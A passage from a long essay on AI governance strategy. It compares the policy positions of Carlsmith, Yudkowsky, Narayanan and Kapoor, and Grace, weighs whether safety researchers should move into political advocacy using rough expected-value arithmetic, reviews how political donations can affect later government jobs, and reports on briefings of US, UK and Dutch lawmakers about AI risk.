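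Carlsmith suggests "building the brakes" early, so that governments could restrain AI if they got stronger evidence of danger. For example, a legislature might require companies to register large data centres and give an agency powers that it could use only after a specified test result or incident. This would probably be easier to pass than an immediate ban, though companies that expected the agency to use its powers would still fight it.

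Carlsmith also expects political will to grow as AI affects more people's lives, but this only helps if those effects come early enough for governments to respond. Someone who accepts Soares's argument about warning shots will doubt that governments would respond well even then.

### Whether a ten-year political career pays off

Timelines affect the choice of a career more directly than the choice of a law. Suppose a researcher could take a fellowship that gives her some influence within two years, or a longer path that gives her five times as much after ten. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the important decisions about AI will still lie ahead in two years, and a 30 per cent chance that they will in ten. If the fellowship's influence counts as 1, its expected value is 0.90 × 1, or 0.9, and the longer path's is 0.30 × 5, or 1.5.

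With these invented numbers, the longer path is better unless she puts the chance that the decisions will still be ahead in ten years below 18 per cent. If seniority only doubles her influence, though, the longer path is worth 0.6 and she should prefer the fellowship. Short timelines alone are therefore not a complete argument against a political career, because the choice also depends on how much more a senior official can do than a junior one. People who have worked in government can judge this better than AI forecasters. In practice she may not have to choose at once, since a fellowship is often the first step on the longer path.

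If a policy slowed AI, for example through a three-year pause, some people who would otherwise have started their policy careers too late would have time to become useful.

### Checking what other countries do

Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country, though less so than about international agreements. He thinks a government that seriously tries to enforce a ban on some kind of research can usually deter most of it, even if a few people continue in secret. His main doubts are about rival countries that don't trust each other.

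Compute is comparatively easy to monitor. The most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Large data centres also need a lot of power and are hard to hide. Inspectors could visit them, and engineers could design chips that report their location or connect only to approved machines.

Research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor, because it needs less of the specialised equipment that an inspector could find. Carlsmith compares the problem with the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked effective verification and so did not stop the Soviet Union from running an enormous weapons programme. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic research everywhere would itself be frightening. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few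 years that nobody was building and deploying AI that could end the world, but he is much less confident about decades.

An agreement to pause AI development is harder to run if it lets countries resume once they can show that doing so is safe. In the United States, a company could give its evidence to a government agency that keeps trade secrets from competitors. An international agency would probably employ people from China, and American officials would worry that anything they told it would reach Beijing. The secrets might then help a hidden Chinese project catch up, which would shorten the pause. An agreement that simply forbids further development avoids this problem, but Carlsmith thinks fewer countries would sign it.

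A paper from the Hoover Institution lists three limits on what governments can do about the most advanced AI: verification, national self-interest, and AI's benefits, which make restraint unpopular. It recommends that governments try to shape AI development and strengthen resilience instead of preventing development. The sceptic in the 2022 thread had similarly argued that if AI first prevents car accidents, then helps with climate change and then cures cancer, it is hard to persuade anyone to stop before the next success.

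Whether rivals want an agreement depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Carlsmith argues that if racing is likely to kill everyone, the AI race may not be the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

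Suppose that the country values a future it leads at 100, a shared one at 70, one its rival leads at 40, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows the country's expected value in each case, using these invented values and Carlsmith's risks.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

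The country does best by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, rushing lowers the country's expected value from 63 to 50, so an agreement could hold without punishment if each side trusts the other to keep it. This kind of game is called a stag hunt.

Now suppose the government thinks the risk is only 5 per cent if anyone rushes and 1 per cent if nobody does. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 95 and holding back is worth about 69. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth about 67 and holding back is worth 38. Rushing is better for the country in either case, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma after all.

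A skilled diplomat can build trust between two governments that fear superintelligence, but she can't do much with a government that believes the second set of numbers until somebody changes its officials' minds about the risk. Changing their minds takes technical evidence and someone they trust to explain it.

### What the main positions ask of politics

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky calls for an international ban on making general AI more capable, which is more than most ask for. He thinks people may not get a second chance if they lose control of a system much smarter than they are, and that nobody knows how close such a system is. Governments would gather the specialised chips used for large models into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. The ban would have to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence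 built in Iceland could kill people in countries that had outlawed it. If a government built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, others would have to be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. He hopes nobody would have to carry out this threat if it were made clear in advance.

Yudkowsky thinks partial measures would not save lives in proportion to their size. If governments shut down 5 per cent of AI research, he thinks, everyone would still die, just slightly later. He also thinks that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the company would replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy its unused chips. On these assumptions, a state law or a single company's promise matters mainly if it makes a treaty more likely.

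Carlsmith values a delay much more than Yudkowsky and Soares do, because he expects alignment researchers to make good use of it, increasingly with help from AI. According to Carlsmith, they doubt that today's researchers can solve the problem, so they would use the time to make people more intelligent. He expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. This explains much of their disagreement about policy. A three-year pause could be decisive if Carlsmith is right about alignment research, but it would be far too short for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. Their plan needs a ban so long that more efficient algorithms and changes of government would become serious problems.

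Carlsmith also estimates when delaying superintelligence is worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive now and how much to future generations. He thinks research could easily achieve a reduction that large each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

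He wants AI companies, national governments and international negotiators all to work on restraint. But he warns that restraint could concentrate power in one country or project, or make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states. He also rejects the idea that the field should give up technical research and work only on a ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject policies that try to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that too many people know how to build it, and that enforcement would have to become harsher as training got cheaper. They note that nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, which is very hard to do without, and say that AI has no equivalent. They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In their 2026 essay, they recommend using AI to find security weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders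 for synthetic DNA more carefully.

Carlsmith thinks chips could play much of that role for a few years. Both views are consistent with the table of falling costs, since a control on chips may work well at first and then weaken as developers need fewer chips. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reason to prepare for everyone to have powerful AI. Someone who expects the first misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone will instead want the controls sooner, because better hospital security would not prevent that.

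Toner takes a position between them on misuse. She agrees that trying to permanently stop the spread of AI won't work, but criticises opponents of restrictions who end the argument there. She proposes using the time before a dangerous capability becomes widespread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build defences. Governments would have to act quickly, but they wouldn't have to prevent the spread permanently.

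Others believe that policy will never stop AGI permanently, so somebody has to solve alignment. Carlsmith agrees with the premise, since he expects restrictions to be too imperfect to last. But people who accept this premise disagree about how much political work is still needed. At an event for people starting policy careers, a student asked whether governments would have to make companies adopt a solution to alignment once someone found one. The speaker, a sceptic about policy, said no, because the companies want to make money and not die, so they would use any method that researchers could prove was safe.

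Critics of this answer pointed out that safety improvements to nuclear weapons took decades to reach the weapons after engineers had worked them out. A safe AI design might also be slower or less capable, which would tempt a company in a close race to do without it. A government might seize the technology during a war and distrust safety advice from outsiders. So even someone who thinks everything depends on alignment research has reasons to want people in government who can get its results adopted. One participant in the discussion held this view and was still planning a career in governance.

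In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) questions whether coordination is as hard as nearly everyone assumes. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and all run companies that are building it. She asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if all four decided they wanted one, given that they are rich and well connected. China's leader would also have to agree, but she asks whether anyone has established that he can't be moved by reasoning or incentives.

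Grace's short post is mostly questions, so it doesn't show that a pause would be easy. Yudkowsky's point that a company can replace its chief executive is weaker when several chief executives act together, but Nvidia could still sell chips to a fifth company. American competition law might also hinder an agreement between rivals to hold back products. Grace's questions are still useful because people who call coordination impossible often don't say who would refuse. If the obstacle is a handful of executives who don't want to stop, years on a congressional staff may be less useful than being able to get those executives to agree.

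### Political facts that technical models leave out

People who agree about AI can also disagree about what politics can achieve. In an online discussion of AI strategy, one commenter guessed that views about alignment explain about 90 per cent of the disagreement. Another replied that people who agree about alignment still disagree a lot, mostly about what different groups might accept, how conflicts between them would unfold, and how organisations that claim to care about safety behave in practice. Neither had measured this, but the second commenter was right that nobody can work out what the Senate will accept from an estimate of how hard alignment is.

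People with opposing risk models can still support the same bill. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI deeply wrong, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, on the grounds that the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while adversaries improve their ability to attack. An experienced coalition-builder would look for such cases.

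Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2026 essay that resilience, the approach they favor, requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, and that the US government does this badly after decades of adding procedures and veto points. Their camp and its opponents both support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet Narayanan and Kapoor could not point to any concrete federal action on these. The president can impose controls on AI companies with far less help. Those controls, which they consider the worse policy, may therefore be easier to adopt simply because they need less cooperation within government.

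When the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and wrote that politicians can be much more sensible than he had once believed. One amendment is little evidence of whether the proposal will pass, but he could get this kind of information only by dealing with politicians, not by thinking harder about superintelligence.

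People who prefer technical work may also call a policy impossible because that justifies staying out of politics. Similarly, people who enjoy campaigning may be tempted to decide that alignment research is hopeless. One writer asked between five and ten people, some of whom had thought about policies to reduce AI risk, what a law against AGI research might look like. All of them said they hadn't considered it, which the writer thought was mostly because such a ban had no political support. The sample is tiny and doesn't show what motivated anyone, but people who haven't worked out what a law would say have little basis for ruling it out.

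People who call a policy infeasible may mean that no legislator would sponsor it, that companies would defeat it, or that inspectors could not detect violations, so it helps to ask which. Technical researchers are well placed to judge the last of these, but they usually know much less about sponsors and votes.

The table compares the main positions. The career advice is mostly an inference from each position, since these writers are mainly discussing policy.

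| Position | Policy it requires | Feasibility on its own assumptions | Implied career advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: a worldwide treaty | International supervision of AI chips and a ban that applies everywhere, backed by force | Hard but possible, as the control of nuclear weapons was | Work on public persuasion, diplomacy or national security |
| Carlsmith: restraint as well as research | Domestic safety approval and international limits on compute | Doubtful even at home; harder still abroad, though limits on compute could work for a few years | Keep many people in alignment research; others should work on regulation, verification and negotiation |
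| Narayanan and Kapoor: normal technology | Transparency, incident reporting and stronger defences throughout society | Technically achievable, but it needs a more capable government | Join agencies, state governments or organisations that defend vulnerable systems |
| Policy can't stop AGI permanently | Enough delay to solve alignment, and possibly rules that make companies use the solution | Delay is possible; a permanent ban is not | Prefer alignment research if well suited to it; otherwise help to buy time or get its results adopted |
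| Grace: coordination may be easier than it looks | A mutual pause by leading companies, with China's agreement | Possibly good, if the people in charge decide they want it | Seek access to executives and senior officials, and learn to negotiate |

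## Arguments over who should leave research for politics

In a series of essays in 2025, Jason Green-Lowe argued that as many governance researchers as possible should become advocates. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington lobbying group that has since closed.

Green-Lowe argued that AI companies take risks with new models because they keep most of the profits while everyone shares the danger. He thought more research would not fix this, since the people involved already understand it. Somebody had to persuade a government to change the companies' incentives. He valued the field's policy work at roughly Q × P, the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so an excellent idea with no advocacy would be worth nothing.

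He also estimated how little attention a policy gets by default. A congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six subjects has 500 hours for technology. If technology includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour a year, most of which is lost to interruptions.

He thought AI companies would adopt good alignment methods on their own, so he directed his advice to governance researchers and not to alignment researchers.

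### Three or four researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe searched organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers and people in government relations or communications as advocates, and he divided managers and support staff according to their organisation's main work. He left out alignment researchers, people who recruit or raise money for the field, government employees and most professors. He did not publish his list, because some organisations prefer not to be known for AI safety, but he offered to show it to people with specific concerns.

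Different choices would have changed the ratio, though not by enough to reverse it:

| Who counts | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's estimate | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With CAIP's ten staff added as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With an allowance for researchers who also advocate | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |
| With three British institutes added as researchers | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

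He excluded CAIP's staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. He made the allowance in the third row himself, assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as good at it as professionals. The fourth row adds GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center for Long-Term Risk, although much of Apollo's work is testing models, which many people would call technical.

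His method probably missed some advocates. An AI safety group can hire a lobbying firm, and a lobbyist with many clients is unlikely to say on LinkedIn that she works on AI governance. A commenter noted that in 2024 several lobbyists from one firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The count is also more than a year old.

### What the next advocate would add

Green-Lowe wanted more advocates than researchers because he thought support staff are only as useful as the team they support. In his analogy, a surveyor can save 1,000 builders a great deal of work, but two friends with a year to build houses by themselves should both be hammering. He placed officials who make rules at the centre, followed outward by advocates, people who draft bills, people who comment on proposals, and theorists. He wanted perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the field to draft bills, and thought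 most existing research was further from the centre than drafting.

The ratio of researchers to advocates can't settle how much one more person in either group would add. If we take his formula literally, and assume that quality is proportional to the number of researchers and power to the number of advocates, one more researcher raises the total by 1/202.5, or 0.49 per cent, and one more advocate raises it by 1/55.75, or 1.79 per cent. On those assumptions, a researcher should switch to advocacy if she would be at least 28 per cent as effective as the average advocate.

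But suppose new advocates mostly take the same message to the same staffers, so each adds only a quarter as much. The next advocate then adds 0.45 per cent, slightly less than the next researcher, even though the headcounts haven't changed.

Green-Lowe had some evidence that advocacy was nowhere near this point. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, including some on the Judiciary Committee, which has jurisdiction over the subject. This doesn't mean that researchers should be the ones to inform them. Green-Lowe thought the best advocates were extroverts who quickly sense what strangers feel, and that few such people choose a career of reading and writing alone. Among other things, he proposed paying headhunters about 20 per cent of a new employee's salary to find experienced lobbyists.

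He also had an interest in the conclusion. The series opened with an appeal for donations to CAIP, and later essays criticised how funders divided their money. His count may still be right, since anyone could repeat it in a few hours, but it would be more convincing if somebody without a lobbying group to fund had repeated it.

### Policies without a promoter

Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies that he thought nobody had properly drafted or promoted. For example, GovAI had proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise to share any enormous future profits, but he knew of no one who had written the clause for a company's charter. Legal researchers had suggested in 2021 that the government assure companies they could discuss safety standards without breaking competition law, but nobody had written the letter for an official to sign.

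He thought drafting improved ideas by forcing people to make choices. When CAIP wrote a model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new AI office. CAIP learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an obvious candidate, doesn't regulate anyone and did not want the job. It then settled on a new office elsewhere in the Commerce Department. A literature review would probably not have turned up NIST's reluctance.

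However, several of his orphaned policies seem to need researchers as much as advocates. CAIP wanted AI developers to carry insurance but never worked out how much coverage to require, which harms it should include, or what would happen if a huge claim bankrupted the insurer. He could find no concrete estimates of the cost or development time of chips that report their location. An advocate who took these ideas to Congress today would get questions that nobody has answered. Answering them would take applied research, which he wanted more of the field's researchers to do, and they could do it without becoming advocates.

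A commenter replied that most ideas should be dropped before anyone drafts them, because some that look promising turn out to be useless or harmful, and thought only three or four of the eleven were clearly good. Green-Lowe agreed that the field could propose five or ten times as many policies as it drafted, but objected to it spending five or ten times as long proposing policies as drafting them.

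He was less worried than the commenter about promoting a bad policy because he thought almost any AI safety law would be better than none. He estimated that CAIP's bill would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. If a life is worth $1 million, preventing a billion deaths is worth $1,000 trillion, so the bill would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by about one in a million each year. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a law increases the risk, for instance by slowing careful companies more than careless ones.

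### Buying time instead of solving alignment

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez had made a similar proposal to alignment researchers in November 2022, in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They thought that about 20 per cent of alignment researchers were working to delay dangerous AI, and wanted 40 to 60 per cent to do so. They assumed that AGI would arrive in five to fifteen years and that alignment was hard. Thomas Larsen later co-founded CAIP.

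Their main argument was that researchers differ greatly in talent. They found it plausible that the best alignment researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher who delays AI by a month gives everyone, including the best, an extra month. They thought people could usually tell within 6 to 12 months of trying whether they had a chance of being among the best, and that those with a chance should stay in research.

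They also thought that time just before AGI would be worth more than time now, because there would be more alignment researchers, who would know what kind of system they had to align, and AI assistants might make a year of research five to ten times as productive.

Very little of this involved politicians. Larsen and colleagues admitted they had little experience of governance, and even less of thinking about governments. They wanted researchers to discuss the risks with staff at AI companies, write papers demonstrating theoretical dangers in real models, and build tests that might persuade a company to delay a release. The proposal supports leaving alignment research to work on persuasion, but it supports going to Congress only indirectly.

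Linch, a commenter on the same proposal, objected that if there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI's capabilities, slowing the 30,000 looked about 100 times less efficient than joining the 300. By that estimate, a researcher would have to be 100 times better at buying time than at research for switching to make sense.

Differences in talent shrink this gap for the median researcher. Suppose 10 of the 300 researchers are each worth 50 median ones. The median researcher then contributes 1/790 of the group's total output, so she can make up for a year away by delaying AI by 1/790 of a year, or about 11 hours. One of the top ten would have to delay it by 23 days. Linch's comparison implies that one person's share of capabilities work speeds AI up by about 18 minutes a year, so the median researcher would need to be 38 times as effective at delaying AI as that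 person is at speeding it up, instead of 100 times.

Persuasion might manage it, because one conversation can affect a whole company. If a team convinced a leading developer to wait a month, and its rivals waited too, the delay would be worth about 65 years of a median researcher's work. If the rivals carried on, the team might achieve nothing or hand the lead to a less careful company. Larsen called this trade-off the strongest argument against the proposal.

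Another commenter thought that half of the suggestions would be harmful if people did them badly, as they probably would, and that the other half were excellent but best done by joining safety or governance teams inside AI companies. Someone else disliked sorting people into types, since a person can do research for some years and persuasion for others.

### The worry about honesty

One commenter on the buying-time proposal worried more about its effect on the people involved than about whether it would work. The commenter thought that people seeking political power constantly find reasons to exaggerate or lie. Honest people would then leave, and the field's concepts would become muddled as its members learned to describe them in whatever way persuaded others. The commenter especially didn't want young people to spend their first few years in the field on persuasion, because it is hard to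 think honestly about an idea while trying to convince others of it.

A reader asked why the field couldn't give up a little integrity while the world was at stake and recover it afterwards. The commenter answered that each small compromise makes the next one easier. In one thought experiment, Gandhi accepts money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder, which also makes him more willing to take the next pill. The commenter also thought alignment was an unusually bad problem to work on with impaired judgement, and said some very able people had already talked themselves into building more powerful AI in the name of safety.

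There was also a practical argument that outsiders would try to use the field for their own ends, because it controlled a lot of money and could direct many talented young people, and that people used to bending the truth would find these attempts harder to notice. Another participant added that people prefer to give power to those who won't abuse it, but a sceptic replied that what matters is whether those who abuse it get caught.

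I think the objection is stronger as advice about a person's first job than as an argument against political work in general. Staffers who catch a lobbyist exaggerating may refuse another meeting, so people who deal with the same offices for years have a selfish reason to be accurate. Researchers can be tempted to mislead too, and Green-Lowe, an advocate, wanted them to be more candid. He complained that some organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk present themselves as ordinary think tanks, and he thought politicians who noticed would stop trusting them.

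His essays do show some of what the commenter feared. He wrote that a "tentative" attitude to most AI governance policies was no longer appropriate, and that supporters should be firm. Someone who works for both a campaign and a research institute will sometimes have to choose between the firmness the campaign needs and the willingness to admit uncertainty that the institute needs. Surveys and experiments can measure whether scientists lose the public's trust when they take political positions, but the effect on their reasoning is much harder to observe.

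### The advice to try technical work first

Also in 2022, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum gave roughly the opposite advice, that even more people early in their careers should try technical safety research. The contributor didn't expect policy to stop AGI permanently, and thought most policy professionals should also know the technical field well so they can judge whom to listen to.

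The contributor also thought it might be easier to start in research and move to policy later than to do the reverse. This seems right for many people. Nickelson went from robotics to the Senate and Julie Chon from finance to the Senate Banking Committee, and both used what they already knew. Two years of answering constituents' letters would be less useful in a research lab, and mathematical skills fade without practice.

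People sometimes encourage researchers to enter policy by arguing that government is desperate for technical staff. The contributor thought this reason was generally overrated, though still potentially important.

A commenter with more than three years in policy disagreed with much of this. The commenter guessed that perhaps 25 people were doing good applied AI policy work, compared with about 200 doing technical safety research, and was not convinced that someone able to do either should become the 200th researcher instead of the 25th policy worker. The guess of 25 left out people who studied long-term strategy. Green-Lowe's much higher count three years later included them, so the two figures can't be compared to measure how fast the field grew.

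The commenter had never personally needed to judge which safety research was useful, and would have asked three to five trusted people. The contributor replied that this still requires knowing whom to trust. They also disagreed about what counts as preparation. The commenter said that a computer science degree or a job at a well-known organisation can help a policy career, but that three months of studying alignment alone won't, and may leave an awkward gap on a CV. After this exchange, the contributor weakened several claims in the original essay.

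### What a political donation can cost later

Someone who stays in research can still support a candidate, and this may affect whether a government later hires them. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025) describes the risks for technical people in the United States. Its anonymous writer, also a technical person, consulted about seven people in policy, some of whom disagreed with each other.

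Donations to federal candidates are public. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* used the records to find donors who work at AI companies and in AI safety, and noted that the Federal Election Commission lists individuals only once their gifts reach $200 in total. Smaller gifts made through platforms such as ActBlue for Democrats and WinRed for Republicans are also public, because federal regulations require platforms that forward donations to report every donor's name.

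Colleagues may also look at donation records. A commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* admitted to checking where powerful people in the field had donated, out of interest and not for hiring. According to *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, several people in AI governance knew of people who had accidentally ruled themselves out of policy jobs by donating less than $10. Its writer had also heard of someone who lost an important appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier. These stories are second-hand, and people who made small donations and still got the job have no reason to report it.

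How much a donation matters depends on the post. I summarized the law from federal statutes, regulations and orders, and the last column gives the donations writer's impressions.

| Post | What federal law allows | What the writer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointee (about 4,000 posts) | The president may choose people for their loyalty | Heavy screening; even tiny gifts can matter |
| Ordinary civil service (about 2.4 million) | Officials may not discriminate over political affiliation, or inquire into it when hiring for the competitive service | Possible informal checks, but not systematic ones; little effect on engineers |
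| Schedule Policy/Career (about 50,000) | Political discrimination is still forbidden, but staff have much weaker protection against dismissal | Less protection against partisan screening |
| Congressional staff | Offices may consider party and political compatibility | Sometimes checked |

Screening ordinary civil servants by their donations would therefore be illegal, as the writer says. The writer calls reports of such screening speculation, but in May 2025 the government's personnel office told agencies to ask applicants for many career posts how they would advance the president's policies. It later said that answering was optional. A rejected applicant could find it hard to prove that a donation was the reason.

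Schedule Policy/Career is a job category for career staff who influence policy. President Trump revived it under a new name in January 2025. Under his order, these staff do not have to support him politically, but they face dismissal if they fail to carry out his policies faithfully. Unlike other civil servants, they cannot take complaints of political discrimination to the independent Office of Special Counsel, so agencies have to police it themselves.

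The writer estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20 per cent harder to become a civil servant under the Trump administration, but gives no data and doesn't define "harder". If it means that the chance of getting a post falls by a fifth, a 10 per cent chance becomes 8 per cent. The writer thinks lacking a security clearance is about as big a disadvantage and suggests getting one, but applicants need an agency or contractor to sponsor them. Being publicly associated with AI safety or effective altruism may be a bigger obstacle than either, and the writer says this was also true under President Biden.

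*Considerations around career costs of political donations* gives different advice to different people:

| Situation | Advice |
|---|---|
| Would give less than $500 a year | Don't bother |
| Can imagine working with only one party | Give only to that party |
| Seriously considering policy and open to a Republican administration, or a student who is still undecided | Give nothing, with an exception for some large donors, who should give only to Republicans |
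| Not planning a policy career, but exceptionally well suited to a Republican administration | Don't give to Democrats |
| Wants to be a nonpartisan public intellectual | Give nothing |
| Most other technical people | Give to candidates they support |

The advice differs by party because a Republican held the White House at the time and the writer thought that administration cared unusually much about loyalty. Giving to both parties doesn't make someone look neutral. The writer thinks that to make up for earlier donations, a donor would need a believable change of heart and donations about five times as large to the other party.

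The writer thinks few researchers need to worry. Government might need one to five very senior technical people from the field over the coming years, and the writer finds it hard to imagine it needing more than 40 while officials are still being choosy. If every researcher avoided donating to stay eligible, politicians who champion AI safety would lose donors over jobs that almost none of those researchers will get. Zach Stein-Perlman, who reposted the essay, agreed that for almost everyone the good done by a large donation far outweighs the personal downside. He advised people who planned to give Democrats less than $1,000 to consider giving either nothing or more.

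One reader thought the caution might put off Republicans, some of whom despise people who calculate how everything will look. Another replied that congressional staff of both parties make the same calculation without an essay prompting them. The second reader's point seems more relevant to someone applying for a job.

### Three people deciding

The following people are invented, and all three are American citizens in 2026.

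The first is 38 and leads a small team at a large AI company that does interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Green-Lowe's count doesn't cover her, because he left out alignment researchers. The buying-time argument does apply, and it favours staying in her case. A year in politics would have to delay dangerous AI by 23 days to be worthwhile if she is one of the ten best in the earlier example, but by only 11 hours if she is closer to the median. She should therefore ask colleagues for a frank opinion of her work before she decides.

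A senior government post, such as running the government centre that tests AI models, could still be worth the interruption. The donations essay has a points test for such jobs, with a threshold of 11. She gets 15 points for her seniority, reliability, citizenship and industry experience, for a likely security clearance, and for being willing to work in the Trump administration and able to get on with people of both parties. She loses one for being publicly associated with AI safety, which leaves 14. If she gave $2,000 to Kamala Harris in 2024, she loses five more and falls to 9, which is below the threshold, so she can go on donating as she likes. The writer still suggests that anyone who scores 8 or more and is excited by such a job talk to an adviser. She also shouldn't wait for an invitation, because the writer says that people who got good government posts had usually spent 6 to 12 months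 making themselves known in policy circles first.

The second person has just finished a computer science degree and can't choose between research and a congressional office. The advice to try technical work first was written for people like him. Suppose a year in policy is worth 3, a year of excellent research 10 and a year of mediocre research 1, and that he has five years before the important decisions have been made. Going straight into policy is worth 15. If he instead tries research for a year, with a 20 per cent chance of turning out to be excellent, and moves to policy if it goes badly, the expected value is 0.20 × 50 + 0.80 × (1 + 12), or 20.4.

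The trial is worthwhile if he thinks he has more than about a 5 per cent chance of excelling. This assumes that one year is enough to find out and that policy jobs will still be open to him afterwards. He should do it in a proper job or a degree programme, since a year of private study would help him less with either career. The honesty objection also supports the trial, because he has not yet worked out what he believes about AI. Until he chooses, he should avoid political donations that would be recorded under his name.

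The third is a 31-year-old policy analyst at a Washington think tank who has published several papers on which AI models a law should cover and has never worked on a campaign. Green-Lowe's argument applies to her. He would ask which officials she has spoken to this month and what they plan to do differently as a result. If she can't name any, he would have her draft the text of a bill with her next paper. After she has spent four weeks writing, he would want her to spend another eight hours getting the work to someone who can act on it.

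She can do this without changing jobs. Under tax law, a charity such as her think tank can publish nonpartisan analysis that takes a position and do limited lobbying, but it cannot campaign for candidates. If the meetings go well, she has some evidence that she would pass the 28 per cent test, and she might apply to an advocacy group or a congressional committee. If she dreads every meeting, she can pass her drafts to a professional lobbyist and return to the insurance question that CAIP never answered.

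Campaign work would teach her more about voters, but she wants to advise both parties, and a season on one party's campaign could make many of the other party's offices unwilling to work with her. That would hardly matter to the other two. Unless she has already decided which party she wants to work with, she should start with the bill.

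## Reports from people who tried political work

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, recounts how Orpheus, an AI governance researcher who writes under that username, sought advice in early 2023 on talking to Congress about AI risk. He worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, and was helping it answer a federal agency's request for comments on AI. He wanted to know how policymakers would react to his ideas. He asked between 10 and 20 colleagues for advice, and the vast majority had never talked to a congressional staffer. Several colleagues encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person told him not to do it.

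CAIS approved the trip, and Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff that May and June. He had written about politics as a student but had almost no practical experience. He prepared by reading political histories and rehearsing with policymakers he knew, asking them to be blunt.

### Briefing people who knew little about AI

Orpheus got his meetings by sending a short mass email to staff who handled technology policy. He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director and chief of staff. They thanked him for answering basic questions, such as how a large language model differs from other AI, and asked how Congress could regulate AI without losing to China. He had instead expected some of them to dismiss extinction as science fiction.

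Many of the people Orpheus met asked to see a draft bill. He had a plan for licensing advanced AI, but it was in a document of more than 20 pages that CAIS was writing for the agency. Halfway through the trip he began bringing a one-page summary, and he later wished he had brought draft legislation too. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing an AI bill or playing a central role in someone else's. He met about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help a bill advance, and he thought most of the trip's value probably came from finding them. He also concluded that people outside Washington overestimate how much happens there in secret.

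García Martínez, a policy adviser at the advocacy group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. MPs' few staff spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff.

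One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. A parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop it from developing anything too dangerous. García Martínez advises starting from what the listener already accepts and leaving out most of the technical detail. Legislators who support a campaign will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues, so they need to remember the argument that convinced them.

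Existential Risk Observatory's *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk* describes a public evening in Amsterdam where two Dutch MPs learned about existential risk from AI. The nonprofit, which organised the event, had earlier hired a former member of parliament as its media adviser. The computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke remotely, and the MPs then joined a panel in a full 320-seat hall. The event cost less than €2,000 and required about four weeks of full-time work from two senior staff. The organisers invited no prominent sceptics because they thought one might make the MPs harder to persuade, so the evening didn't test how well the case would hold up against opposition. Both MPs asked for another meeting, but the organisers didn't expect them to act soon because AI was one of about fifty issues each had to follow.

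In its first year, the Existential Risk Observatory aimed to increase coverage of AI and existential risk in the Dutch national press by 25 per cent. Seven articles appeared in 2021 without its help, and it added two, which exceeded the target. But two articles are too few to show whether coverage changes what politicians do.

### Asking for something specific

A parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through one of her explanations to ask what a single legislator could do about the problem. In her early 2026 update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that she has since tried to mention the next steps much earlier.

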